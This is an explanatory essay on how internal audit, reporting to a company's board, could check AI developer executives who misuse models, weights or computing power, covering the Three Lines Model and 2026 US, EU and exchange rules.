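# Internal audit reporting to the board as a check on executive misuse of AI systems

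## What internal audit is, and where the Three Lines Model places the chief executive

Internal audit is a company's examination of itself on behalf of its board of directors. A team of auditors, usually employees and sometimes contractors, chooses parts of the business to examine, gathers evidence about how they run, and tells the board whether their rules and safeguards work. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, was founded in 1941, and most of the vocabulary companies use for internal audit comes from its papers.

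At a company that builds advanced AI models, the board might want its auditors to catch executives who misuse those models. But most of the people who operate the company's safeguards work for those same executives. A security engineer answers to a manager, who answers to a head of security, who answers to the chief executive or to someone one step below. This chain works well enough when a junior employee steals a file. But if the chief executive wants the file, everyone in the chain who might object depends on the chief executive for their pay and their job. Internal audit is the usual corporate remedy because its head normally answers to the board.

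### Who the auditors work for

In auditing, a control is any rule, process or technical barrier meant to keep a risk within limits, such as a requirement that two people approve a payment or a log of everyone who opened a file. Assurance is a conclusion, backed by evidence, about whether controls exist and work. The IIA values the assurance that managers give the board about their own departments, but it considers auditors' assurance more objective because auditors are independent of management.

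The board is the group of directors at the top of the company. It normally appoints the chief executive and can remove them. It deals with auditors mostly through its audit committee, which oversees financial reporting and auditors and normally consists of non-executive directors. The internal audit function gives the board independent assessments of the company's governance, risk management and controls. Its head is the chief audit executive, whatever their job title.

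External auditors come from an outside accounting firm, and their main product is an opinion on the company's financial statements, which shareholders and lenders read. An AI developer's financial statements could be accurate even if a founder kept a private copy of its best model. Internal auditors can examine anything the board has put within their remit, including computer systems and how a research department handles its data. According to the IIA's *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013), outside bodies generally gather less extensive information about a company's risks than its own staff do.

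A chief audit executive usually has two reporting lines. Functional reporting is to a body that approves the auditor's mandate, plan, budget, appointment and removal. Day-to-day matters such as expenses, office space and staff procedures go to a manager, which is called administrative reporting. The Society for Corporate Governance (2026), an association of corporate secretaries and company lawyers, says internal auditors commonly report in substance to the audit committee and administratively to a senior manager. If this arrangement is followed, the chief executive may sign the chief audit executive's expense claims but has no say over whom to audit, how many staff to use, or whether the auditor keeps the job.

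### What leaders could do with a developer's models

An AI developer's leaders are its founders, chief executive and other top executives, and anyone acting on their instructions. Executive misuse is their use of the company's models, weights, training process or computing power for purposes that the company has not authorised or that the law forbids.

Executive misuse of AI systems can take four forms. A leader could use a model without its safeguards, so that it carries out requests it would refuse from a customer. A leader could copy the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would let anyone with the copy run the model out of the company's sight. A leader could secretly change a model's training or standing instructions so that it favours the leader's interests while appearing to serve its users. Or a leader could divert computing power, for example to run thousands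 of copies of a model on a private project.

Staff do versions of all these things legitimately. Researchers run models without safeguards to test them, engineers move weights between data centres, training teams adjust a model's behaviour, and someone has to decide which project gets the chips. Much of this work needs privileged access, meaning access that lets a person change systems, permissions or records, or use a model without its normal safeguards. Misuse differs from routine work in its purpose and the approval behind it. Many ordinary controls rely on sign-off from someone senior, so they don't prevent misuse when that person is the one making the request.

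### The model in 2013, 2020 and 2026

The Three Lines Model is the usual way to describe who checks whom inside a company. Its origins are unclear. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, found a similar scheme in a 1999 document of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, and thinks the first explicit mention was probably in a UK Financial Services Authority report or an academic paper, both from 2003. Regulators began to recommend the model after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. According to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a commentary from a risk-software company, the European federations of risk managers and internal auditors published a diagram of the three lines in 2010, and the IIA adapted it for its own paper of January 2013.

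That paper sorts the people who deal with risk into three groups. The first line consists of operational managers, who own the risks, build controls into their systems and run them daily. The second line consists of functions such as risk management, compliance and financial control, which management sets up to help build those controls or to monitor them. Internal audit is the third line and examines the work of both. The IIA wrote that second-line teams have some independence from operating managers but remain management functions, and so "cannot offer truly independent analyses to governing bodies" (its general term for boards). A table near the end of the paper shows the second line reporting primarily to management and internal audit reporting primarily to the governing body.

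The 2013 paper was less clear about the chief executive. Its diagram put senior management in a separate box under the board, outside all three lines, and its text treated senior managers and the board as the main parties the lines serve. Compliance Week's *IIA's 'Three Lines of Defense' updated to stress collaboration* describes each line in the original model as reporting up to senior management. On a literal reading, the chief executive was someone the auditors served and hardly someone they could audit.

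The IIA revised the model in July 2020. It dropped the word "defense", explaining in its announcement that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves, and it rebuilt the text around six principles:

1. Governance requires a governing body that is accountable to stakeholders, managers who act and manage risk, and independent internal auditors who supply assurance and advice.
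2. The governing body delegates responsibility and resources to management, and it establishes and oversees the internal audit function.
3. Management's responsibility covers both first-line roles, which deliver products and services, and second-line roles, which help to manage risk. A company may blend the two or separate them.
4. Internal auditors give independent assurance and advice on whether governance and risk management are adequate and effective. They report their findings to management as well as to the governing body.
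5. Internal auditors stay independent of management's responsibilities. That independence rests on accountability to the governing body, "unfettered access" to people, resources and data, and freedom from bias or interference in planning and carrying out audits.
6. All roles together create and protect value when they align with one another and with the interests of stakeholders.

Under Principle 4 of the Three Lines Model, internal audit by default reports its findings to management as well as the governing body. This suits ordinary audits but is a problem when the chief executive is the subject. The rest of the paper provides a way around it. The IIA wants the governing body to hire and fire the chief audit executive, approve and resource the audit plan (the list of audits for the coming period), serve as the auditor's primary reporting line, and meet with the auditor without management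 present. The Three Lines Model mentions administrative reporting to a manager only in a footnote, as something that may also happen.

The 2020 revision also changed the chief executive's place in the model. In *Explained*, a November 2020 guide, the Chartered IIA, the institute's affiliate for the UK and Ireland, credited Principle 5 with removing an ambiguous layer of "senior management" between the auditors and the governing body. Senior managers now belonged to management, alongside everyone in the first two lines, and the chief executive was the most senior of them.

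The model bears on executive misuse because its first two lines both report up to the chief executive, while internal audit, the third, reports to the board. A diagram in IIA-Australia's *CAE Roadblocks* (2026) shows lines 1 and 2 inside the line-management structure and line 3 outside it. A chief risk officer or chief compliance officer may also have a direct line to the board, and the IIA notes that the law requires such arrangements at some regulated financial institutions. But it also holds that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their work forms part of management's own decisions. A chief risk officer has a route around the chief executive only if the company or its regulator adds one, whereas the chief audit executive has one as part of the job.

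On 8 July 2026 the IIA replaced the 2020 paper, last updated in September 2024, with a Statement of Position, *Assurance and Advice in Support of Effective Governance: Three Lines Model*. It also published a companion statement on enterprise risk management, the company-wide effort to identify, assess and monitor risks. The new model keeps the three lines. Management owns and manages risks, second-line roles provide "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge", and internal auditors deliver independent assurance and advice "without assuming management responsibility" (quoted by the governance writer Norman Marks in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, 2026). Protecht judged that the document is not materially different from the 2020 paper and that most of the new material concerns coordination, reliance on one another's work, and overlapping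 roles.

The relevant changes are in emphasis. The IIA now names the board as the primary audience. Under a March 2026 draft, boards would determine "what level and combination of assurance and advice is needed" and be accountable for the effectiveness and independence of the functions that give them assurance. The Society for Corporate Governance objected that boards typically play a less active part in structuring such work, and asked the IIA to make clear that directors oversee these matters but are not directly responsible for ensuring them. The objection is understandable from people who advise directors on their liabilities. It also shows how reluctant some companies would be to have their boards take the initiative, as they would need to in a case against a chief executive.

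The draft listed the "essential elements" of independence: reporting relationships, authority over the scope and planning of audits, unrestricted access to information, and protection from retaliation. The Society wanted the IIA to treat these as a whole, so that nobody would judge a company's auditors insufficiently independent merely because one or more elements were missing. That may be reasonable for most audits, but it is a poor rule when the chief executive is the subject, because each element blocks a different way of silencing an auditor. The chief executive could punish an auditor who has full access to the records but no protection from retaliation, or withhold the records from one who is protected. According to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), the final Statement still treats independence as a foundation of credible assurance, supported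 by functional reporting to the board, which helps auditors raise issues without undue influence.

The most debatable part of the 2026 documents concerns audit heads who also run second-line work, such as compliance or risk management. The 2020 paper acknowledged that this happens but said that auditors are not independent of an activity they run, so a qualified third party must provide any independent assurance the board wants on it. The IIA says the new Statement reaffirms that appropriate safeguards must protect the auditors' independence in these cases. The companion statement allows a chief audit executive to supervise other functions that provide assurance, again with safeguards. Protecht welcomed the safeguards but doubted that they resolve every concern about auditors reviewing their own work. It added that a less charitable reader might see the profession as expanding its role.

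The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), a newsletter for directors, cites a survey in which 80% of audit and risk professionals saw no risk to independence in the responsibilities that the second and third lines share. The respondents were, in effect, assessing themselves. If the chief audit executive at an AI developer also ran the team that monitors who copies the model weights, the auditors would be reviewing their own work on the control most likely to expose a leader's private copy. The chief audit executive would also be doing a management job, and the chief executive heads management.

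### The three lines at an AI developer

*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* maps the model onto a provider of AI services in the obvious way. In that 2023 paper the department that develops and operates the system is the first line, the risk management department that acts as a check on it is the second, and the internal audit department verifies the work of both. Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives more detail on the first line. At a medium-sized laboratory, responsibility for risk would begin with the research leads in charge of individual projects and rise, often through a layer of mid-level managers, to a chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. He would have a chief risk officer report both to the chief executive and to the risk committee of the board. (When Schuett wrote, in 2022, public information gave no sign that such laboratories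 had adopted the model.)

The table below applies the scheme to one form of misuse, a chief executive who wants a private copy of the weights.

| Line | Teams | Whom they answer to | What they can do about the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Research, engineering and product | Project leads, then the chief technology or scientific officer, then the chief executive | Make it, or refuse and risk their jobs |
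| Second | Security, safety, risk and compliance | Their own heads, then the chief executive; some heads may also have access to the board | Block it or spot it in the logs, unless the chief executive tells them to drop the matter |
| Third | Internal audit | The audit committee for mandate, plan, budget and appointment; a manager for administration | Examine the logs and permissions, and report to the audit committee without the chief executive's consent |

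Real teams don't fit neatly into these rows. Marks points out that information security staff design and operate controls, which is first-line work, and also monitor and challenge other people, which is second-line work. Safety teams at an AI developer also do both kinds of work. A group that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is helping to build the product, while a group that tests a colleague's model before release is checking it. The distinction makes little difference for executive misuse, because both groups work for the chief executive.

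Their expertise matters more. A safety researcher can probably tell from the record of a training run that someone has slipped in an odd set of examples, but a typical auditor can't. Auditors would therefore rely on second-line staff to interpret the records, and perhaps to supply them. Schuett relays an old criticism of the model from banking, that the second line may not notice that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. Auditors who accept the security team's summary of access logs have the same problem, and here the person with a motive to edit the summary is the security team's boss. The "unfettered access" in Principle 5 therefore has to mean access to the original records.

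Timing also limits the third line. Auditors examine things periodically, so they are not normally there to stop someone copying from a server. Controls run by the first two lines have to do that. Auditors can test in advance whether those controls would withstand a request from top executives, and look afterwards for signs that someone got past them.

### Criticisms of the model

*Changing banking for good* (2013), the report of the UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, sharply criticised the three lines. Many banks had adopted the system with their regulators' active encouragement, and the commission concluded that it appeared to have promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". The commission found that responsibilities had blurred, that staff in risk, compliance and internal audit lacked the status to challenge the front line, and that much of the system had become box-ticking.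 It also said that senior executives "promptly donned the blindfolds" because they knew that nobody would punish them for what they could not see.

In response to concerns about blurring between the lines, the Chartered IIA's *The three lines of defence* says that companies and regulators must preserve the boundary between the third line and the other two. The IIA's revisions have not obviously made the rest of the model clearer. Marks notes that the 2013 paper named six examples of second-line functions, that the 2020 version listed only subjects they might focus on, and that the 2026 Statement gives no examples at all. Finance departments and even production supervisors could now qualify. He recalls IIA leaders telling him in 2013 that the model was meant to explain how internal audit relates to everyone else, and he doubts that the current version still does this or would change any decision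 a board makes. His complaint seems right about the second line, but it does less to weaken the case for internal audit as a check on a chief executive, which needs only the boundary between management and the auditors to be sharp. Confusion over whether a security team belongs to the first or second line is tolerable. It is a bigger problem if a chief audit executive takes on second-line work, and the 2026 documents offer safeguards for that case, although a flat prohibition would have been simpler.

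The worry that the model creates false comfort is harder to answer. Schuett quotes two scholars of the model, Davies and Zhivitskaya, who summarize it as "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". At an AI developer, an engineer who receives an unusual request from the chief executive's office could easily assume that security has cleared it. The security team could assume that the chief executive has the authority to make it, and the auditors could assume that security is watching. A director who has seen the three-lines diagram in a board paper could assume that these checks are working.

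The commission recommended that the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit each have direct access and accountability to the board, with much greater protection for their independence. It didn't propose scrapping the functions, so its complaint was largely that the banks had built a weak version of the model. Its remedy for the auditors is close to what the IIA wrote into Principle 5 seven years later. Schuett likewise argues that the criticisms in general are about real shortcomings but don't discredit the whole model, and that the useful question for an AI company is how to implement it well.

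That defence would be more convincing with data, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines reduce risk. The model is nonetheless close to universal in some industries. In a 2015 survey covering 166 countries, 75% of internal audit professionals familiar with the model said their organisation followed it. The figure was 88% in a 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. Schuett treats this popularity as weak evidence for the model, though it could reflect habit. He also treats the model's failure to prevent past scandals as weak evidence against it, though the cause could have been poor implementation.

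There is somewhat more evidence for internal audit alone. One study that Schuett cites, based on a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinationals in Germany, found that managers of audited business units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. But perceived risk in a business unit is very different from misconduct by a chief executive, and Schuett warns that findings from other industries may not apply to AI companies.

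Lack of expertise is another weakness. Arndorfer and Minto, whose 2015 critique Schuett summarises, argued that the second line often lacks the expertise to challenge the first, and that internal audit is only as good as its auditors' knowledge and experience. Both problems are probably worse at an AI developer than at a bank, because the people who build the systems understand them best. A board can at least fix this weakness by paying to hire or borrow technical staff for its auditors.

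The remaining objection is that, within the company, the third line can bypass the chief executive only by reporting to the board. If the directors will not confront the chief executive, an accurate audit report changes nothing. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that non-executive directors at the banks had lacked "the capacity or incentives to challenge the executives". The IIA acknowledges that in some jurisdictions the chief executive may sit on the governing body or even chair it. At a company under founder control, the chief executive may also hold the votes that elect the directors.

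One reply is that an auditor's written finding still matters with a passive board, because directors who have received it can no longer plead ignorance, the main excuse the commission heard from bank leaders. This gives timid directors a reason to act, but it does little about directors who are loyal to the chief executive.

Arndorfer and Minto proposed a more structural fix, a fourth line made up of supervisory authorities and external auditors who work closely with the internal auditors. The IIA had already accepted in 2013 that outside bodies could count as additional lines, but cautioned that they usually see less than the internal lines do. Davies and Zhivitskaya, again according to Schuett, reported that further lines would over-complicate the model and that neither firms nor regulators wanted structural change. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* proposes a milder version,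 in which the audit committee examines whether the three lines work, with an external auditor's help if necessary. A chief executive would find it harder to pressure an outside firm than an employee, but under that proposal the firm comes in only if the committee decides to call it.

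## What law and stock exchange rules require of AI developers

The IIA cannot require anyone to adopt the Three Lines Model. An AI developer must have an internal audit function only if a law, a regulator or a stock exchange requires one. In late 2026, the clearest such requirement for a US developer came from the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). Developers that were privately held or listed on Nasdaq could lawfully operate without an internal audit function. Even at companies that must have internal auditors, no rule specifically directs them to examine how leaders use the company's models.

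### Private developers

No general US statute requires a private company to have internal auditors. The profession has also concentrated on listed companies. In a letter to US regulators, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) said it had asked for a mandate covering all publicly traded companies. Newer laws apply to companies because of the models they train, so they cover private developers too. Of these, the European rules go into the most detail about internal governance.

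The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this category if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and keep the models secure. They can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. Commitment 8 of the Code's safety and security chapter covers who is responsible for what inside the company.

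Signatories undertake to allocate four responsibilities:

- Oversight of risk management goes to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
- Ownership of the risks goes to executives who run activities such as research and product development.
- Support and monitoring go to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run those activities.
- Assurance goes to someone who tells the board, or the other independent body, whether the company's risk processes are adequate. The Code gives a chief audit executive and a head of internal audit as examples.

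This is recognisably the Three Lines Model, but the Code does not require internal audit. Internal assurance providers are among those who may hold these responsibilities, but only "if available". A signatory is presumed to meet the assurance part of the commitment if the person in charge has the support of an internal audit function "or equivalent", with outside assurance where appropriate. A developer could probably assign assurance to a board sub-committee with a few technical staff. Smaller companies have a lighter option, in which the board itself periodically assesses the risk processes. The Code does not specify who appoints and dismisses the person giving assurance.

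Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the Code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes Commitment 8, and Meta declined to sign. The European Commission enforces the AI Act, not the Code. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand information, evaluate models and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A signatory that neglected Commitment 8 would lose its easiest way of showing that it complies with the Act. A company that never signed must show compliance by other means.

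Whether the assurance would cover a chief executive depends on how a company applies the Code. The company must consider risks including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. The Code's security provisions also treat insiders as a threat to a model's weights. A chief executive is an insider, so an auditor could reasonably test whether the protections would stop one. But the Code does not call for this test, and it does not cover misuse with no link to a systemic risk, such as running a private trading business on the company's chips.

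California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main governance duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties, how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, and what governance practices ensure that staff carry out these processes. Companies can choose these practices themselves. An internal audit function would qualify, and a regular meeting of managers might too. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits by an outside firm.

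SB 53's language on governance is vague, but the law is useful to auditors because a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For example, if a large developer commits in its framework to having two people approve any export of weights, a chief executive who told an engineer to skip the second approval would put the company in breach of state law. An auditor could check the company's records against the framework.

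The act also requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting violations of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The company must send the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation, and must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person but must still share it with the others.

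This exception removes the duty to inform the accused, but it does not expressly forbid anyone from telling them, and it does not bar the accused's subordinates from working on the investigation. Only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents can use the channel, so a data-centre engineer who noticed an unusual transfer of model weights might not qualify.

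New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026 to follow SB 53 closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It too requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal governance. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act does not require an anonymous reporting channel that leads to directors, and neither state requires an internal audit function.

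### Listed developers

Section 303A.07(c) of the NYSE's rulebook requires every listed company to have an internal audit function to give management and the audit committee "ongoing assessments" of the company's risk management processes and internal controls. The NYSE's *Text of the Proposed Rule Changes*, from a 2013 amendment, allows a company to outsource the work to any provider except the firm that audits its accounts. The audit committee must help the board oversee the function's performance and periodically meet separately with the internal auditors. The NYSE (2026) exempts controlled companies, where one person or group holds most of the votes for directors, from some of its governance rules, but not from this one.

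The rule requires much less than the IIA does. It doesn't give the audit committee the power to appoint or dismiss the chief audit executive, or to approve the audit plan. The exchange's commentary expects the committee to discuss the function's responsibilities, budget and staffing, but as part of its review with the external auditor. A company could apparently comply with two internal auditors whom the finance chief hires, pays and directs, as long as the committee meets them and oversees their work. The rule has internal auditors give their assessments to management as well as the committee, with no exception for findings about management.

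Nasdaq does not require listed companies to have an internal audit function. Weil's *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026), a law firm's August 2026 comparison of the NYSE and Nasdaq rules, lists internal audit as "Not addressed" by Nasdaq. Many of the larger Nasdaq companies have the function anyway, according to Romanek's *NYSE Proposes Extending Internal Audit Transition Period*. In February 2013 Nasdaq asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, to approve Rule 5645, which would have required every listed company to "establish and maintain" an internal audit function. The SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rule Change* (2013) recorded the proposal's withdrawal that June. Compliance Week reported that Nasdaq withdrew it because of the "breadth and nature" of comments from listed companies and others, and that it intended to revise and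 resubmit the proposal.

Both exchanges require an audit committee of at least three directors, all of them independent. Members may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company. A Nasdaq company can have this committee without having an internal auditor to report to it. The independence tests mostly cover jobs, payments and family ties. As Weil notes, even a large shareholding does not by itself disqualify a director on either exchange, and an old friend of the founder could pass. Newly listed companies also get time to complete the committee. Under the Nasdaq phase-in that the SEC (2024) described, only one member has to meet the requirements on the first day of trading, a majority within about 90 days, and all of them within a year.

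The NYSE gives a newly listed company one year to set up internal audit, a period that the SEC (2013) approved for companies going public. On 31 July 2026 the exchange asked to extend this to five years. *IPOs* (Dunshee, 2026) sets out its reasons. Companies had complained that management is already stretched in the first year after listing, when it is upgrading accounting systems and hiring staff. The NYSE added that new directors need time to learn the business before they can help design a useful internal audit function, that federal law already imposes other checks, and that Nasdaq has no internal audit requirement.

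CFO Brew's *Auditors oppose NYSE proposal to push back internal-audit timeline* reviewed more than 100 comment letters and found that the vast majority raised concerns about the change or opposed it. Many of these critics have an interest in the outcome, since the IIA and its allies represent internal auditors, but some of their objections are strong regardless. Brad Schafer, an accounting professor, pointed out that the NYSE had not identified how many companies struggle with the one-year deadline or assessed the costs of delay. Jeffrey Mahoney of the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents shareholders, noted that the exchange was relying on federal safeguards that the SEC had itself proposed to weaken. A rare supporter, John Heagy of the accounting firm Cherry Bekaert, wrote that five years might be excessive but that one year is fast.

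A year seems tight for building a good audit team at a company whose technology few auditors understand, but five years is far too long for an AI developer. ChatGPT was less than four years old when the NYSE filed its proposal. During the transition, the existing rules would at least require the audit committee to oversee the design of the internal audit function and meet the staff responsible for it.

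Comments closed on 8 September. Goodwin's *NYSE Seeks to Extend Internal Audit Transition Period to Five Years* (2026) says the SEC has 45 days to decide, extendable to 90. It is unclear whether the SEC has approved the change, so a developer that lists on the NYSE in December 2026 may have until the end of 2027 or 2031 to set up an internal audit function. Romanek rightly points out that the NYSE would be stricter than Nasdaq either way.

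Hong Kong, where the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in January 2026, has a rule between the two. Its exchange's corporate governance code says companies should have an internal audit function, on a "comply or explain" basis. A company without one must review the need for it every year and publish its reasons for not having it. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) has told US regulators that Hong Kong "require[s]" internal audit, which overstates the rule, because a company can lawfully explain instead. The explanation would still be useful to anyone studying a developer, since Nasdaq companies don't have to publish one.

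### What Sarbanes-Oxley tests

The NYSE's argument for delay relies on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act applies to companies listed on either exchange but doesn't require them to have an internal audit function. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the company's financial reports. Section 404(a) requires management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting each year, and section 404(b) requires the external auditor to give an opinion on those controls at companies above a certain size. Section 301 requires the audit committee to set up a confidential, anonymous channel for employees' concerns about accounting and auditing.

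These requirements concern the accuracy of the accounts. Testers look at who can change the ledger, approve a payment or record a sale, and at the computer systems behind those tasks. For example, they would test whether an engineer can alter the billing database, but they would normally have no reason to test whether the chief executive can use a model without its safeguards, because a secret conversation with a model does not make the reported revenue wrong.

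Under the SEC's rules, control over financial reporting also includes ways to prevent or promptly detect the unauthorised acquisition, use or disposal of company assets, if it could materially affect the financial statements. A model's weights are an asset in the everyday sense, but companies generally record research costs as an expense when they incur them, so the balance sheet may show only a fraction of what the weights are worth. Copying the weights also leaves the original in place, so the accounts would show no loss.

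A related law requires listed companies to have adequate "internal accounting controls". After Russian hackers compromised the software company SolarWinds, the SEC argued that these controls included the protection of the company's source code and other crucial systems. A federal judge in New York dismissed that claim in 2024, ruling that the phrase refers to financial accounting and not to cybersecurity in general. The same reasoning would probably defeat an attempt to apply the law to model weights.

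Sarbanes-Oxley could still expose some executive misuse. If a chief executive used the company's computing power for a private business, the costs would appear in the accounts, and someone checking invoices against approved projects might notice. The certifying officers must also tell the external auditor and the audit committee about any fraud, however small, that involves management, though this duty is of limited use when a certifying officer commits the fraud.

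In May, the SEC also proposed to narrow the act's reach. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, wrote that the plan would let about 81% of the US-based companies the SEC analysed skip the external auditor's opinion on controls. Umesh (2026) reported that accounting firms were fighting to keep more than $400 million in fees, and that the SEC had not approved the plan as of 21 September. A very large developer might still need the opinion. The plan would matter less for executive misuse than for accounting fraud, but it would weaken the NYSE's claim that other laws will protect investors while a company has no internal auditors.

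### Rules that could reach the leaders

The listing rules most relevant to leaders' conduct cover conflicts of interest. Both exchanges require the audit committee, or another independent body of the board, to review transactions between the company and its executives, directors or major shareholders that are large enough to require public disclosure. According to Weil, the NYSE requires this review beforehand and expects the committee to prohibit deals that are against the interests of the company and its shareholders. If a chief executive's other company wanted to rent the developer's chips, independent directors would have to review the deal. But someone has to bring the deal to the committee, and a leader who is secretly misusing a model won't do that. Internal auditors could look for undeclared deals, but the exchanges don't require them to.

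Banking regulators set much stricter rules. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, issued guidelines in 2014 for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In December 2025 it proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion. Under the guidelines, a covered bank has an internal audit function whose head sits one level below the chief executive. The board's audit committee approves that person's appointment, removal and pay, along with the audit charter and audit plans. The auditors keep an inventory of all material activities, assess the risks of each, and report their conclusions and the important problems to the committee in writing.

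The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, similarly says in its 2012 guidance, *The internal audit function in banks*, that every activity and every entity of a bank should fall within the internal auditors' scope. The guidance is not law, and national supervisors decide how to apply it. If an AI developer had to follow the same standard, the chief executive's use of models would fall within the auditors' scope without a special rule.

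In US banking law, the Federal Reserve's Regulation O requires a bank's board to approve larger loans to its directors and executives in advance, with the borrower abstaining. The loans must also generally be on ordinary market terms. Lawmakers recognised that the people who run a bank have unusual access to its money. No comparable rule covers the people who run AI developers, though they have unusual access to their companies' models.

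Delaware corporate law also governs Anthropic, OpenAI and many other US companies, whether or not they are listed. In *Caremark* (1996), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings important information about legal compliance to the board. Later decisions established that directors can breach this duty either by completely failing to set up a reporting system or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it, for example by disregarding clear warnings.

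*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more concrete. A listeria outbreak at Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, killed three people. Managers had received test results showing contamination, but the board's minutes showed no sign that the directors had heard about them. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety. The company argued that it had complied with food regulations and that managers reported to the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court still allowed the shareholders' lawsuit to proceed, because food safety was central to the business and the complaint supported an inference that the board had made no effort to monitor it.

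By analogy, the directors of an AI developer would be in a weak legal position if they had no way of learning about unauthorised use of its most capable models. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers owe a similar duty of oversight within their own areas. A head of security who saw signs that the chief executive had copied a model's weights would therefore have a legal reason to tell the board.

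Breach is very hard to prove, though. Plaintiffs have to show bad faith, and carelessness isn't enough. The judge in *Caremark* thought this might be the hardest theory in corporate law for a plaintiff to win on. In *Marchand*, the court decided only that the complaint was strong enough to proceed. A board that has made any real attempt to set up a reporting system will usually defeat the claim that it had none, even if the system was poor. Shareholders also need internal documents to make their case, and in 2025 Delaware narrowed their right to inspect company records.

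The courts are also more willing to find that directors breached their duties when the company has broken the law than when it has managed a business risk badly. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a case against SolarWinds' directors over the same hack, partly because the shareholders had not shown that the company violated any law. The new AI statutes may change this for AI developers, because a company that breaks its own SB 53 framework has violated state law. Directors who consciously ignored warnings of such a violation would find it harder to call it a business risk.

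Even then, Delaware law would let a board choose its own reporting system, such as internal audit or a safety committee that hears directly from technical staff. The duty mainly gives directors a reason to want a source of information that the chief executive doesn't control.

| Rule | Who is bound | Is internal audit required? | Is leaders' use of AI covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYSE section 303A.07(c) | Companies listed on the NYSE, after a transition period (one year, with five proposed in 2026) | Yes | Not specifically; auditors could include it under risk management |
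| Nasdaq listing rules | Companies listed on Nasdaq | No; an audit committee is required | No, apart from disclosable deals with insiders |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Companies with publicly traded shares in the US | No | Only where it affects financial reporting |
| Hong Kong governance code | Companies listed in Hong Kong | Comply or explain | Not specifically |
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 8 | Developers that sign the safety and security chapter | No; internal audit "or equivalent" is one way to comply | Only where it bears on systemic risk, including insider threats |
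| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | No; they choose their governance practices | Partly, through rules on weights, internal use and anonymous reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from 1 January 2027 | No; they choose their governance practices | Partly, through the published framework |
| US guidelines for large banks | Large national banks, not AI developers | Yes, with the audit committee controlling appointment and removal | Not specifically, but the scope includes all material activities |
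| Basel Committee guidance | Banks, as national supervisors apply it | Yes | Not specifically, but the scope includes every activity |
| Delaware oversight duty | Directors and officers of Delaware companies | No; a good-faith reporting system is required | Possibly, where misuse breaks the law or threatens something central to the business |

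## Finding out whether an AI developer has an internal audit function

Private developers and Nasdaq companies aren't legally required to have internal auditors, so an outsider can't assume that a given AI developer has any. An outsider would need to find out whether the company has an internal audit function, whether that function reports to the audit committee, whether its work covers AI risk, and whether it covers leaders' own use of models. These are separate questions, because auditors could report to independent directors and still spend all their time checking invoices.

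Public evidence from 2026 shows that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, each had an internal audit function or was building one. There is much less evidence about whom the auditors report to. Neither SpaceX's audit committee charter nor the three companies' job advertisements mention audits of how leaders use models.

### Which evidence counts for most

Securities filings and audit committee charters are the best public evidence of whether an AI developer has an internal audit function. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits and SEC action, so its lawyers check the wording. In an audit committee charter, the board sets out the committee's duties. According to a guide for US audit committees by the accounting firm EY, stock exchanges require each committee to have a written charter. The audit charter is a separate document that sets the internal auditors'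 authority, scope and access. An outsider could answer most of their questions by reading it, but companies seldom publish it.

Committee charters list what directors are supposed to do, which may differ from what they do. Lawyers also tend to start from templates. EY's sample charter has the committee meet separately with the internal auditors, so that clause in a real charter reveals little about the company. The verbs are more informative, because a committee that "approves" the audit plan can reject it, while one that "reviews" the plan may only be able to raise objections.

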